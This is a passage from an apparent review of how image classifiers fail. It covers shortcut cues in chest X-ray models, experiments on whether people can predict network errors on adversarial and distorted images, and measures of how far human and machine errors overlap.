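Both results can be true because the AUC depends only on ranking. Suppose everyone in one group, sick or healthy, gets a score 0.1 higher than a comparable person in another group. Within each group, the sick still rank above the healthy just as often, so the AUCs are equal. But if both groups have the same detection threshold, more healthy people in the first group exceed it. An assessor who compares only AUCs would miss this difference.

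The same study compared 299 models whose encoders differed in their pretraining. In most of them, false-positive rates differed by race. The typical gap was about nine or ten percentage points, whether the pretraining images had their natural racial mix or equal numbers from each group. Removing demographic terms from the text reports used in pretraining made little difference. Even an encoder that started from random values produced a gap of about nine points. Pretraining is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, and balancing its data is unlikely to be enough to close it.

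### The price of removing a cue

Removing a hospital shortcut lowers a model's score at the hospitals that supplied its training data. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, equalising the pneumonia rates at those hospitals lowered the AUC there from 0.899, in the most unbalanced group, to 0.739, but raised the Indiana AUC from 0.641 to 0.732. A developer who chooses models by their score at the training hospitals would reject the more reliable one.

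*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia classifier made insensitive to whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. "Adversarial" here means a training method that discourages the classifier from keeping a chosen piece of information, not the use of altered images. The classifier did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary one. This method needs examples in which the cue and the disease do not always occur together. DeGrave and colleagues point out that common techniques for making a model ignore the data source cannot work if all positive images come from one source and all negative ones from another.

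Race is harder to remove because it is not tied to one visible feature. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) applied LEACE to the embeddings of chest X-rays. This method removes whatever a linear classifier could use to predict a chosen attribute, but more flexible probes still recovered some demographic information. It is still unclear how much diagnostic accuracy would fall if the rest were removed. If the signal overlaps with real signs of disease, deleting it will make diagnosis worse for some patients. For the gap in false-positive rates, examining the threshold may be more useful than trying to erase race from the embedding.

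### Checks before release

The most direct check is to test the model at outside hospitals. The designer freezes the model and its threshold, runs it on images from several hospitals that supplied no training data, and reports the results separately for each hospital, department and patient group. Even without the Indiana images, scoring the combined model separately at Mount Sinai and NIH would have shown that its AUC was inflated.

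Testing a classifier at other hospitals does not reveal a shortcut that works at all of them. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A classifier may learn to detect the tube, and it will pass at any hospital that treats patients the same way. It may then miss a collapsed lung in a new patient who has no tube yet and most needs the diagnosis. A drop in performance at another hospital can also have causes other than a shortcut. Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as showing pneumonia even if the report only mentioned it as a possibility, so some of the difference between hospitals may come from labelling.

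A designer can use a probe to test whether the hospital, the scanner or the patient's race can be predicted from the model's internal values. This requires records of those attributes, so a probe will not find a cue that nobody recorded. A linear probe can also miss information that a more flexible one recovers, as the LEACE result illustrates. A successful probe does not show that the diagnosis depends on the information. Running the same probe on an untrained network would at least show how much of the probe's success comes from the images rather than from the model's training.

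Designers can run a similar check on the data before training the diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each respond to one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. The method found both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method can find only properties for which someone has built a detector.

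Filtering by frequency lets a designer test a model without first guessing which cue it uses. The designer removes one frequency band at a time from the test images and compares the change in the model's scores with the change in radiologists' judgements, separately for each type of abnormality. If only the model loses accuracy, it may depend on detail that the radiologists do not need, or it may fail because filtered images are unlike its training data. Retraining on filtered images rules out the second explanation, but the designer is then testing a different model. Filtering also cannot isolate a cue that is present at every frequency, as signs of race are in chest X-rays, or one that shares its frequencies with the disease.

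## Experiments that ask people to predict machine mistakes

Kidd was surprised when two cars did not respond at all to reflective clothing, and most radiologists did not expect a network to identify a patient's race from an X-ray. Such cases show that specialists can fail to foresee what a machine will do, but not how often they fail. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments to measure people's predictions. The results seem to conflict, partly because the experiments set people different tasks.

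### Three prediction tasks

Three tasks are easy to confuse:

- In *label guessing*, participants know that a model has made a mistake on an image, and they name the wrong label it gave.
- In *failure prediction*, participants look at an image and say whether the model will get it right.
- In *condition prediction*, participants say which circumstances will make the model err, before anyone has tested it in them.

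Only "failure prediction" is an established term. Safety assessment needs condition prediction most, because assessors have to decide which conditions to test. Someone who hears that a detector missed a police car with its lights flashing may easily guess that glare was involved, yet might never have thought of filming a police car at night. Failure prediction also leaves out the hardest part, choosing the image, because someone else has already done it.

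### Guessing the label of a strange image

The main evidence that people can foresee these mistakes comes from experiments in which they guess a machine's labels. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight such experiments, with about 1,800 people recruited online. Participants were told about a machine that names what is in a picture but sometimes "gives surprising answers". They then saw pictures that had led to such answers and guessed what the answers were.

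Four of the experiments used 48 "fooling" images, abstract patterns that a program had evolved until the network AlexNet labelled them as familiar objects. AlexNet labelled a round golden blob as a bagel, for example. In the simplest version, participants chose between the network's label and a random label from another image in the set. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. In a harder version, participants chose from all 48 labels, and 88% of them still did better than chance.

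The other experiments used patterns resembling television static, handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with a misleading surface texture. In each, more than 80% of participants matched the machine more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people's intuition reliably predicts the label a machine will choose, even for a picture designed to fool the machine.

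The researchers made an exception for changes spread thinly over a whole picture, like those in a photograph of a panda that a network labelled "gibbon". They doubted that people could see a gibbon in it even with only two labels to choose from. They thought this might reflect the limits of the eye more than any difference in how people and networks recognise objects. That distinction matters to psychologists, but an assessor who cannot see the change will fail to foresee the error in either case.

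The experiments did not test Firestone's claim, made in an interview with VentureBeat, that people "have a good intuition for when a machine will misbehave". Participants already knew that every picture had produced a surprising answer, so they never had to say when the machine would go wrong.

Zhou and Firestone showed another group the same 48 patterns and simply asked, "What is this?" This group matched the network about as often as the group that had tried to think like a machine. The result suggests that even people trying to predict the machine chose the label that looked best to them. That approach works only as long as the network responds to something people can see.

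### How strong the agreement was

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They objected to counting how many participants beat chance, because a participant can do so by a tiny margin. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average, so two matches were enough to beat chance. The original method also counted half of the participants with exactly one match. By that method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the network.

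The table sets the original measure beside the average share of images on which participants matched the network, as Dujmović and colleagues calculated it.

| Images | Choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
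| Fooling patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling patterns, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Television static | Eight images for one label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Nine digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with an altered patch | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Computer-drawn objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

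Both columns of results are correct. People picked up something real (first column), but it helped them little (second column). In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched the network on even half of the images.

The agreement also came from a minority of the pictures. A few looked like the object in the network's label, such as a pattern labelled "chainlink fence". Others shared a feature with that object, such as the repeating rectangles in the image labelled "computer keyboard". On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. When Dujmović and colleagues ranked people's answers by popularity, the network's label came ninth or tenth on average.

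They then ran new experiments to see what the effect depended on. In one, they took ten of the fooling patterns and changed only the wrong answers on offer. For a glowing orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", they replaced the random alternatives with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also contain a glowing orange curve. Across the ten images, participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time on average with random alternatives and 28.5% with the closer ones. Guessing would give 25%.

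The researchers chose the closer alternatives by their own judgement of what suited the pictures, so this selection caused some of the drop. Random alternatives bias the result upward, since people can often rule them out by colour alone. The network, by contrast, had all 1,000 of its labels available and still gave its label with more than 99% confidence.

People's agreement with the network depended just as much on the choice of image. For each of ten labels, Dujmović and colleagues compared the fooling pattern that people found most like the labelled object with the one they found least like it. Agreement was well above chance for the first set and below chance for the second, although the network was equally confident about both. The researchers also made new static-like images with a standard attack, and participants did no better than chance on any of them.

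A reviewer who can explain one error after the fact may therefore be unable to explain the next one, even if the network gave the same wrong label. The reviewer at least knows that label, whereas an assessor planning tests must predict it without a list of answers to choose from. Zhou and Firestone thought it unlikely that people could easily name the network's label without such a list.

### Faint changes and forced choices

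*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used changes as faint as those in the original adversarial examples, which neither of the earlier studies did. The researchers made two altered versions of one photograph, each designed to push networks towards a different wrong label. Participants saw the versions side by side for as long as they liked and were asked, for example, which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

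If people were insensitive to the changes, they would pick each version half the time. In three experiments of this type, each with about 390 participants, people picked the version that networks would also have chosen slightly more than half the time. This preference was measurable even when no pixel value had changed by more than two of the 255 steps, and it grew with larger changes. In one experiment, the same pair of pictures came with two different questions, and the answers shifted with the question, so people were not just picking the more distorted picture.

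The effect on participants was very small. At the faintest level of change in that experiment, they chose the expected picture in 52% of trials, while a neural network that had not been used to design the changes chose it in 85.3%.

People can choose at a rate of 52% without noticing the change. In a forced choice, someone who sees no difference still has to pick one picture, and a weak influence on those picks shows up when researchers average thousands of them. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. At 52%, researchers would need about 2,500 independent choices to distinguish the result from chance by the usual threshold of two standard errors, so someone reviewing a single image could not use the signal.

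Participants also knew from the question what to look for, and they had a second picture for comparison. An assessor usually has one image and no reason to think of cats. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single altered images and asked what they were, participants made few errors and still saw an omelette, even with changes of 16 steps.

How strongly a picture swayed people was only weakly related to how strongly it swayed a network. Across the three experiments, the correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. The study is good evidence that people and networks share some sensitivity to faint patterns, but it gives assessors no way to find those patterns by looking.

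Participants responded more to changes designed with self-attention networks, a newer type that relates distant parts of an image to one another, than to changes designed with convolutional networks. Changes from the newer type tended to follow the edges of objects, which may make them easier for people to pick up. This comparison used changes of 16 steps, so it is weak evidence about the faintest ones.

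### What drivers expect of altered road signs

Garcia, Chen and colleagues, in *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, turned to failure prediction in a setting closer to safety work. They recruited 230 people online and analysed the answers of 166, all of whom had passed checks for attention and held a driving licence. The survey covered 11 types of American road sign, including stop, yield, speed limit, school zone and roundabout signs. It used two pictures of each type in four versions:

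- the original picture
- a version with a faint adversarial change across the image
- a version with more visible adversarial markings, of a kind that an attacker could put on a real sign
- a version with its pixels scrambled

Participants rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was about their own judgment, for example "I think this image shows a 'stop' sign". The other was that current AI technology would classify the picture as that sign. The researchers did not tell participants that any of the pictures had been altered.

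| Version | Average rating, both statements together |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.16 |
| Faint change | 6.16 |
| Visible markings | 6.15 |
| Scrambled | 2.54 |

Participants rated AI slightly below themselves overall (5.18 against 5.33), and this gap did not differ significantly between the four versions. They therefore expected AI to recognise the attacked signs about as well as the originals. According to Garcia and colleagues, AI should have failed on both attacked versions, so participants trusted it too much.

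The survey measured drivers' expectations more convincingly than their error, whose size on a real road is unknown. The team did not test the signs on a car, but took the expected failures from earlier research on the attacks, including a report that the visible markings reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0%. An attack designed for one network may not work on another. Zhou and Firestone also note that a small rotation or change of size is often enough to undo a faint attack, and a moving car's camera records a sign at many sizes and angles.

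The nearly identical ratings probably have two different causes. The faintly changed signs looked almost the same as the originals, so participants had no reason to rate them lower. The markings were visible, but anyone who noticed them must have judged them harmless, as people do with reflective strips. Garcia and colleagues did not ask participants what they had noticed. Every statement also named the correct sign, so a participant who agreed whenever the sign was legible would have produced the same pattern without thinking about AI.

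Another result suggests that people project their own priorities onto the machine. Participants rated both themselves and AI higher on signs they considered more important for safety, though the researchers acknowledge that participants may simply have been more familiar with those signs. The usual training error doesn't account for a sign's importance, so a stop sign gets no extra weight unless developers add it.

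### Learning a model's habits from feedback

People can get better at predicting a model's failures if they see how it behaves. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) studied a model that answers questions about photographs. When asked for the colour of a small object, the model might name the main colour of the whole picture, and it answered even when the object was not there. Participants predicted whether the model would answer correctly and, in a separate task, which of 1,000 possible answers it would give.

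Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues recruited 280 people online for the main published experiment, reported in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018). Each worked through 100 photographs with one question, such as "Is it raining?" or "How many people are there?" Some participants got feedback after each of the first 50 photographs. The table shows how often participants predicted correctly on the other 50.

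| | Will it answer correctly? | What exactly will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 58% (always say "yes") | 31% (its most common answer to that question) |
| People without feedback | 63% | 21% |
| People with feedback | about 76% | 51% |

Without feedback, people's predictions were barely more accurate than always expecting the model to succeed. With feedback, lay people learned useful things about when the model fails within half an hour. For example, they learned that it was poor at counting and tended to say "no" when asked about rain, whatever the picture showed.

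Participants learned from the model's own mistakes, though, and the test photographs came from the same source as the practice ones. So the experiment does not show whether someone who has learned how a model behaves in daylight can predict what it will do at night.

The model was also wrong in about 42% of cases, which gave participants many errors to learn from. SMIRK's detector, by contrast, found 97.9% of pedestrians in its tests, so fifty random examples would contain about one miss. A person who always predicted success would be right 97.9% of the time without foreseeing any failures. Because accuracy is a poor measure of foresight when errors are rare, an experiment on such a system would have to count how many of the misses people predicted and how often they predicted a miss that didn't happen.

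### Whether heat maps help

Developers often try to make a model more predictable by explaining its decisions. The most common explanation for images is a heat map of the areas that most influenced the decision, like the saliency maps that DeGrave and colleagues used on chest X-rays. Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave some participants heat maps and others a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers. Neither significantly improved participants' predictions, with or without feedback. The researchers also tried the tasks themselves and found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

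Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found that the benefit depends on what the model has learned. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks:

- In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass.
- In the second, a classifier told two plant families apart by their leaves, which is hard for anyone who is not a botanist.
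- In the third, a classifier trained on the photo collection ImageNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier was wrong on half of the pictures, so participants could not succeed just by naming the animal. They studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new ones, and did this three times. Some saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. Otherwise a map that gave the answer away would have looked useful. The researchers measured the benefit as

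usefulness = accuracy after studying with explanations / accuracy after studying without them

so a value above 1 means that the explanations helped. They combined the values from the three rounds into one score. The table shows participants' accuracy in the last round for two of the six types of heat map, and for a control map that had nothing to do with the classifier.

| Studied with | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
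|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Control map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Heat maps helped most when the classifier relied on the background. A map that highlights the snow points to a cue that people can see and name. For the foxes, none of the six types of map helped significantly. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heat map shows which areas the classifier used but not what it responded to there. If the map highlights the ears of both species, participants still do not know whether the ears' shape, colour or texture mattered. In support of this, they found that the maps were least useful when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked most alike.

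The same limit would apply to several of the failures described earlier. A heat map over a pedestrian's legs would not show whether the detector had responded to the strips, the glare around them or the outline of the trousers. If the cause is a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, the map may have no specific area to highlight. These are inferences, since the experiment included no invisible causes.

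Technical quality scores did not help identify good explanations. A common check is to remove the pixels that an explanation map highlights and measure how far the classifier's score falls. Maps that did well on this check were no more useful to people than other maps, and perhaps less useful.

Explanations can also make people too trusting. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 small studies with 950 online participants and four kinds of explanation. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the class names so participants had to rely on the explanation. With Grad-CAM heat maps on bird pictures, participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

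Participants' acceptance of a prediction was therefore almost no guide to whether it was correct. If a model is right 80% of the time, a safety reviewer who judged its heat maps as these participants did would accept predictions that were right about 81% of the time.

In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM explanations of bird images, participants chose correctly in 71.2% of cases when the model was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong. The explanations therefore helped least with the images the model got wrong, which are the ones that matter for safety. Participants became slightly less confident in their own understanding after they learned their scores.

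*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people to put fine-grained numbers on vague ideas such as similarity. It also criticizes how the study presented prototype-based explanations, which compare parts of a picture with parts of training images. For these, Kim and colleagues hid values that the model uses. These objections weaken the results for prototypes more than those for heat maps.

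### Newer studies and artificial participants

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested how explanations affect prediction. Participants learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify plots of values over time. The explanations were heat maps that covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the part of the plot that determined the answer. The researchers built the AI's rule themselves, so they knew exactly how wrong each map was, which nobody knows for a real photo classifier. However, the plots are far simpler than street scenes.

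Other researchers have replaced the people with language models. *ConSim* (2025) gives a language model examples of a classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, then asks it to predict the outputs for new inputs. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), researchers have turned to this method because experiments with people are hard to run at scale. According to the paper's subtitle, language models can bypass the explanations, so an accurate prediction does not necessarily mean that the explanation helped.

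Using a language model in place of people has a more basic problem for studying human foresight, because the model may pick up regularities that people miss, or miss things that are obvious to them. Its score can help researchers compare explanations cheaply, but they cannot use it to establish what a safety assessor would have foreseen.

### Which task each experiment tested

| Study | What participants did | Task |
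|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Firestone; Dujmović and colleagues | Matched images to the labels that networks had given them | Label guessing |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Chose which of two altered pictures looked more like a named object | None of the three; it measured a bias in perception |
| Garcia and colleagues | Rated whether AI would recognise a given sign | Failure prediction |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Said whether a model would answer correctly, or what it would answer | Failure prediction, and label guessing without being told that the model had erred |
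| Colin and colleagues | Predicted which of two labels a classifier would give | Failure prediction, for participants who knew the right label |
| Kim and colleagues | Judged predictions from their explanations | Closest to failure prediction, but after the model had answered |

None of these experiments tested condition prediction, but a design tool called *fAIlureNotes* (2023) supports something close to it. If a model recognises a cat, the tool may suggest trying "An image of a cat at night" or "Many cats", because vision models tend to do worse on dark or cluttered images. It then finds or generates such pictures, and designers compare the model's output with what they expected. This makes it easy to follow up a suspicion. But the suggestions come from weaknesses that people already know about, and a designer has to describe the condition in words that produce a useful picture, which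 "A cat after a camera software update" would not.

The computer-vision checklist by Zendel and colleagues is better evidence about specialists' foresight, although in its test, evaluators marked hazards in existing images.

Most participants in the experiments above were online workers with no special training. Those in *HIVE* rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. Professional safety assessors might do much better because they know that adversarial attacks exist, can ask for confidence scores and training data, and have seen other systems fail. Their experience could also mislead them if they expect a new model to fail the way the last one did. Kim and colleagues call for studies with experts in the relevant field, and Colin and colleagues note that the best explanation for a novice may not suit an expert.

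A direct test would give assessors a description of a system before anyone ran it in the conditions being tested. The assessors would first suggest conditions that might cause errors, because a ready-made list would remove the need to think of flashing lights themselves. They would then receive a list that could include fog, reflective strips, flashing lights and a change of image compression, along with harmless conditions, so that marking everything as dangerous would not earn a good score. They would rank all the conditions by how much they expected performance to fall, and the researchers would then measure the actual falls. Comparing the assessors' results for visible and invisible causes would show whether professional experience helps with both.

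## How far human and machine errors fall on the same images

Someone who has to guess which images a model will get wrong can start by asking which ones they would find hard themselves. That works only if models and people get the same images wrong. Researchers can check this without asking anyone for a prediction, by giving people and models the same images and comparing their errors.

### Measuring the overlap

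Two observers who are each right 95% of the time may err on exactly the same images or on entirely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced *error consistency* in *Beyond accuracy* to tell these cases apart. It measures how much two observers' errors overlap beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The measure adapts Cohen's kappa, which social scientists and doctors use to measure agreement between raters.

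If the two observers have accuracies p and q, chance alone would make them both right or both wrong on a share e of the images:

e = p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If o is the share on which they are actually both right or both wrong, then

error consistency = (o − e) / (1 − e)

A value of 1 means two observers err on exactly the same images, and 0 means their errors overlap only as much as chance would produce. The measure ignores which wrong label each observer gives.

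Suppose a person and a model each label 1,000 images and each get 50 wrong. Both have an accuracy of 0.95, so e = 0.905. The table shows how the score depends on the number of errors they share.

| Shared errors | Observed agreement | Error consistency | Share of the model's errors on images the person gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 100% |
| 2.5 (chance) | 0.905 | 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 80% |
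| 25 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 50% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1 | 0% |

In the third row, the person and the model both get the same 1% of the images wrong. An assessor who checked only the images they would get wrong themselves would find 10 of the model's 50 errors. Those images are still worth checking, because the model gets 20% of them wrong, compared with about 4% of the rest. The images people find hard can therefore be more likely to produce model errors and still account for only a minority of them.

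*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains error consistency with a hypothetical model that copies a person's result on some images and answers independently on the others. If the model and the person are equally accurate, error consistency equals the share of copied results, so a score of 0.16 corresponds to copying about one in six.

Unequal accuracies limit how high the score can go. In one of the 2020 experiments, people recognised 75% of black silhouettes on average and the networks 54%. Even if a network with that accuracy had failed on every silhouette that a typical person missed, the score would have been only about 0.56. If one observer makes no errors, the score is 0 whatever the other's accuracy.

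The score is also noisy. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers with a true error consistency of 0.5. Even with 400 images, the range covering 95% of the results was about 0.2 wide, and it was wider for observers who were almost always right or almost always wrong. This is a problem for safety work, where both the person and the system are usually right.

### People agree with people, and networks with networks

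The 2020 study compared people with 16 convolutional networks. One experiment used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Error consistency was 0.331 on average between two people, but 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, which is modelled on the primate visual system, did no better, at 0.066. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.080.

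A car's camera will rarely capture images that set texture against shape, but line drawings also gave values close to zero. On ordinary photographs, where people and networks were both right about 96% of the time, the more accurate networks agreed slightly less with people. That comparison included only two people, so it is weaker evidence.

The networks agreed with one another far more than with people. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had an agreement score of 0.711 on the texture images. The highest score for any pair of networks was 0.793, although that pair had quite different designs. As with adversarial examples, a second network may therefore add little protection against the first one's mistakes.

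### Errors on small photographs

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, looked for the same differences using CIFAR-10 photographs. They used three sets of labels from online workers, each about 82% correct, and trained classifiers on such labels with 13 methods designed to cope with label errors. The classifiers were 84.5% to 90% accurate on 10,000 other images. Their mistakes tended to resemble one another's but differ from people's, even though people had supplied the training labels. Training them on different sets of human labels, or using different network designs, did not change this.

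The paper does not report error consistency, but it can be calculated for some pairs from the paper's figures. The most basic classifier was right on 84.96% of the images, one set of human labels was right on 81.88%, and at least one of the two was right on 95.82%. Their error consistency was therefore about 0.1, and 72% of the classifier's errors fell on images whose human labels were correct. Error consistency was about 0.56 between the same classifier and a second one, even though the team had picked the second classifier that complemented it best.

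Some of the human errors were probably slips by hurried online workers. Such slips are more or less random, which lowers their overlap with any other observer's errors. A majority vote of the three human label sets was right on 91% of the images, so many of the workers' errors were not shared by other workers either. A low overlap score between a person and a machine is therefore hard to interpret without the score between two people for comparison.

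Sorting the images by difficulty gave a more useful result for an assessor. Liu and colleagues first ranked the images by how hard they were for machines, using either a classifier's confidence or the number of other classifiers that got the image right. As the images got easier for machines, machine accuracy rose steeply, with a slope of 1.00 on both measures, while human accuracy hardly rose, with slopes of 0.11 and 0.08. When they instead ranked the images by how hard they were for people, both human and machine accuracy fell as the images got harder.

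Images that people find hard are therefore likely to be hard for the machine, but many images that are hard for the machine are easy for people. The worked example has the same asymmetry. An assessor who would find an image hard has a reason to test the machine on it, but should not skip a test because the image seems easy.

Human and machine errors differ enough that human labels can also improve a classifier's accuracy. When the team replaced the basic classifier's low-confidence answers with human labels, accuracy rose by about five percentage points. Replacing them with answers from the best of the other classifiers raised it about half as much, even though every classifier was more accurate than the people. This method only corrects errors that the machine makes at low confidence.

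### Comparing errors at the same level of difficulty

Blur, noise and low contrast have no common unit, so a "medium" setting may be easy for people with one distortion and nearly impossible with another. Xu, Dickens and colleagues addressed this in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (March 2026) by measuring each distortion by its effect on people. They reused laboratory data on 14 kinds of altered image, with four participants for each setting, and tested 31 models on the same images.

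To put the settings on one scale, they converted each accuracy a into ln(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. They then calculated

difficulty score = (average for altered images − average for unaltered images) / standard deviation for unaltered images

On unaltered images, people's converted accuracy averaged 2.14 (about 89% correct), with a standard deviation of 0.28. If people get 75% right at some setting, the converted value is 1.10 and the score is (1.10 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −3.7. Distortions that look different are equally hard for people if they have the same score.

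A statistical model sorted the settings into four groups: nearly unaltered, moderately hard, very hard and unrecognisable. People did no better than guessing in the last group, so it couldn't show whether a model fails like a human, and the team left it out of the comparison of models.

Xu and colleagues measured similarity by error consistency and by how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong label. They averaged the two measures for each model and divided the result by the value for pairs of people, because even people do not agree perfectly. The table shows how the three families of model ranked.

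| Type of model | Moderately hard images | Very hard images |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text | Closest to people | Closest to people |
| Convolutional networks | Similar to vision-language models | Furthest from people |
| Vision transformers, which use self-attention | Furthest from people | Similar to vision-language models |

Vision-language models were the most consistently similar to people, and the ranking of the other two families reversed as the images got harder. Under heavy blur and noise, the error consistency between people and convolutional networks was close to zero. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

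Accuracy did not predict these rankings. Vision transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks on easy images, but their errors on moderately hard images were less like people's. A team that replaces a convolutional network with a more accurate transformer may therefore become worse at predicting which images the model will get wrong. The same could happen if the team keeps the network but starts using it on heavily distorted images instead of lightly distorted ones.

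People and models made some of the same mistakes. Moderate distortion sometimes made one object look like another, and models then tended to give the same wrong label as people. An assessor can predict these errors by looking at the image.

Language may not be what makes the vision-language models more similar to people. The convolutional networks were all trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million images, whereas the vision-language models were trained on much larger collections. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a model's design from that of its training. The statistical tests treat the models as the sample, so they probably understate the uncertainty from having only four people per setting.

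### Do newer and larger models err more like people?

The gap between people and models has narrowed on some tests. Most of the laboratory data that Xu and colleagues reused come from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). The paper compared 85,120 responses from 90 people with the responses of 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and blurred or noisy images. By then the best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the sets, but the models still erred on different images than people did.

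The size of the training set mattered most for accuracy. Training on ten to a thousand times as many images also often raised error consistency with people, but on some sets of images it did not. Changing the training method helped less. Networks that learned without labels behaved much like ordinary ones. Adversarial training made networks rely more on shape, as people do, but also made them worse at coping with ordinary distortions. Rotating the images by 90 degrees halved these networks' accuracy.

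*LAION-C* (2025), a later benchmark, uses altered images meant to be unfamiliar even to models trained on huge collections from the web. Error consistency between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. The 2020 values were below 0.1, but they came from different images, so comparing the two does not directly measure progress. Even at 0.45, if a person and a model were both 95% accurate, about half of the model's errors would be on images that the person gets right.

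Claims that one model is more human-like than another need more caution. When Klein and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in the 2021 data, the gap between people and machines remained, but many differences between models could have been due to chance. A very accurate model may also get a low score because it makes fewer errors than people do. To avoid this, Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right about half the time, so that the score depends only on how many results the model would have to copy from people.

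None of these studies covers the large commercial models released in 2026. The vision-language models Xu and colleagues tested were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are much smaller than current systems that can discuss pictures. The newer systems may make errors more like people's, but better accuracy alone would not be evidence of that.

### When the comparison is unfair

Testing people and machines differently can make them seem to see differently. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) gives an example based on earlier work by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped and blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. Human recognition fell by an average of 71 percentage points at the last step, while recognition by algorithms given the same crops fell by only 14. Ullman and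 colleagues concluded that machines lacked something essential to human recognition.

But the crops had been chosen to test the limit of human ability. When Funke and colleagues repeated the procedure and let a network choose its own crops, its recognition fell by 99 percentage points at the last step, and the supposed difference disappeared. People and the network still needed different details to recognise an object, which matters more to an assessor than the size of the drop.

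High accuracy can also mislead people about what a network has learned. In another experiment, people and a network judged whether an image contained a closed outline. People were right 88% of the time and the network 99.95%, but the network did little better than guessing when the lines changed in thickness or colour, which suggests that it had not learned what "closed" means. A second network, which could use only small patches of the image, still got close to 90%, apparently by detecting the loose ends of short lines. People would normally follow the whole outline, so they might not notice that small patches were enough.

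Three differences between people and machines are especially hard to remove:

- People have a lifetime of visual experience, while a network has only its training images.
- People need time to look, while a simple network processes every image in the same fixed number of steps.
- People answer with everyday words such as "dog", while many networks choose from 1,000 narrow categories, including individual breeds.

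The experiments by Geirhos and colleagues dealt with the last two fairly well. In the 2021 study, people and networks received images of the same size and chose from the same 16 categories. The researchers grouped the networks' narrower labels to match these categories. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain. Agreement between people, measured under the same conditions, provided a baseline.

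People and networks still differ in experience, so the results do not show that networks must see differently from people. More varied training might remove much of the difference. But an assessor needs to know whether an existing model's errors fall on the same images as people's, and on these tests most do not, whatever the reason. The objection also does not affect the finding that networks agree strongly with one another, since that finding does not depend on how people were tested. Rankings of individual models are much less reliable.

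The short viewing time makes the comparison with the networks fair, but an assessor reviewing test images can look at them for as long as they like, and will recognise some that they would have missed in a fifth of a second. The laboratory figures may therefore understate how many of a model's errors occur on images that an assessor finds easy.

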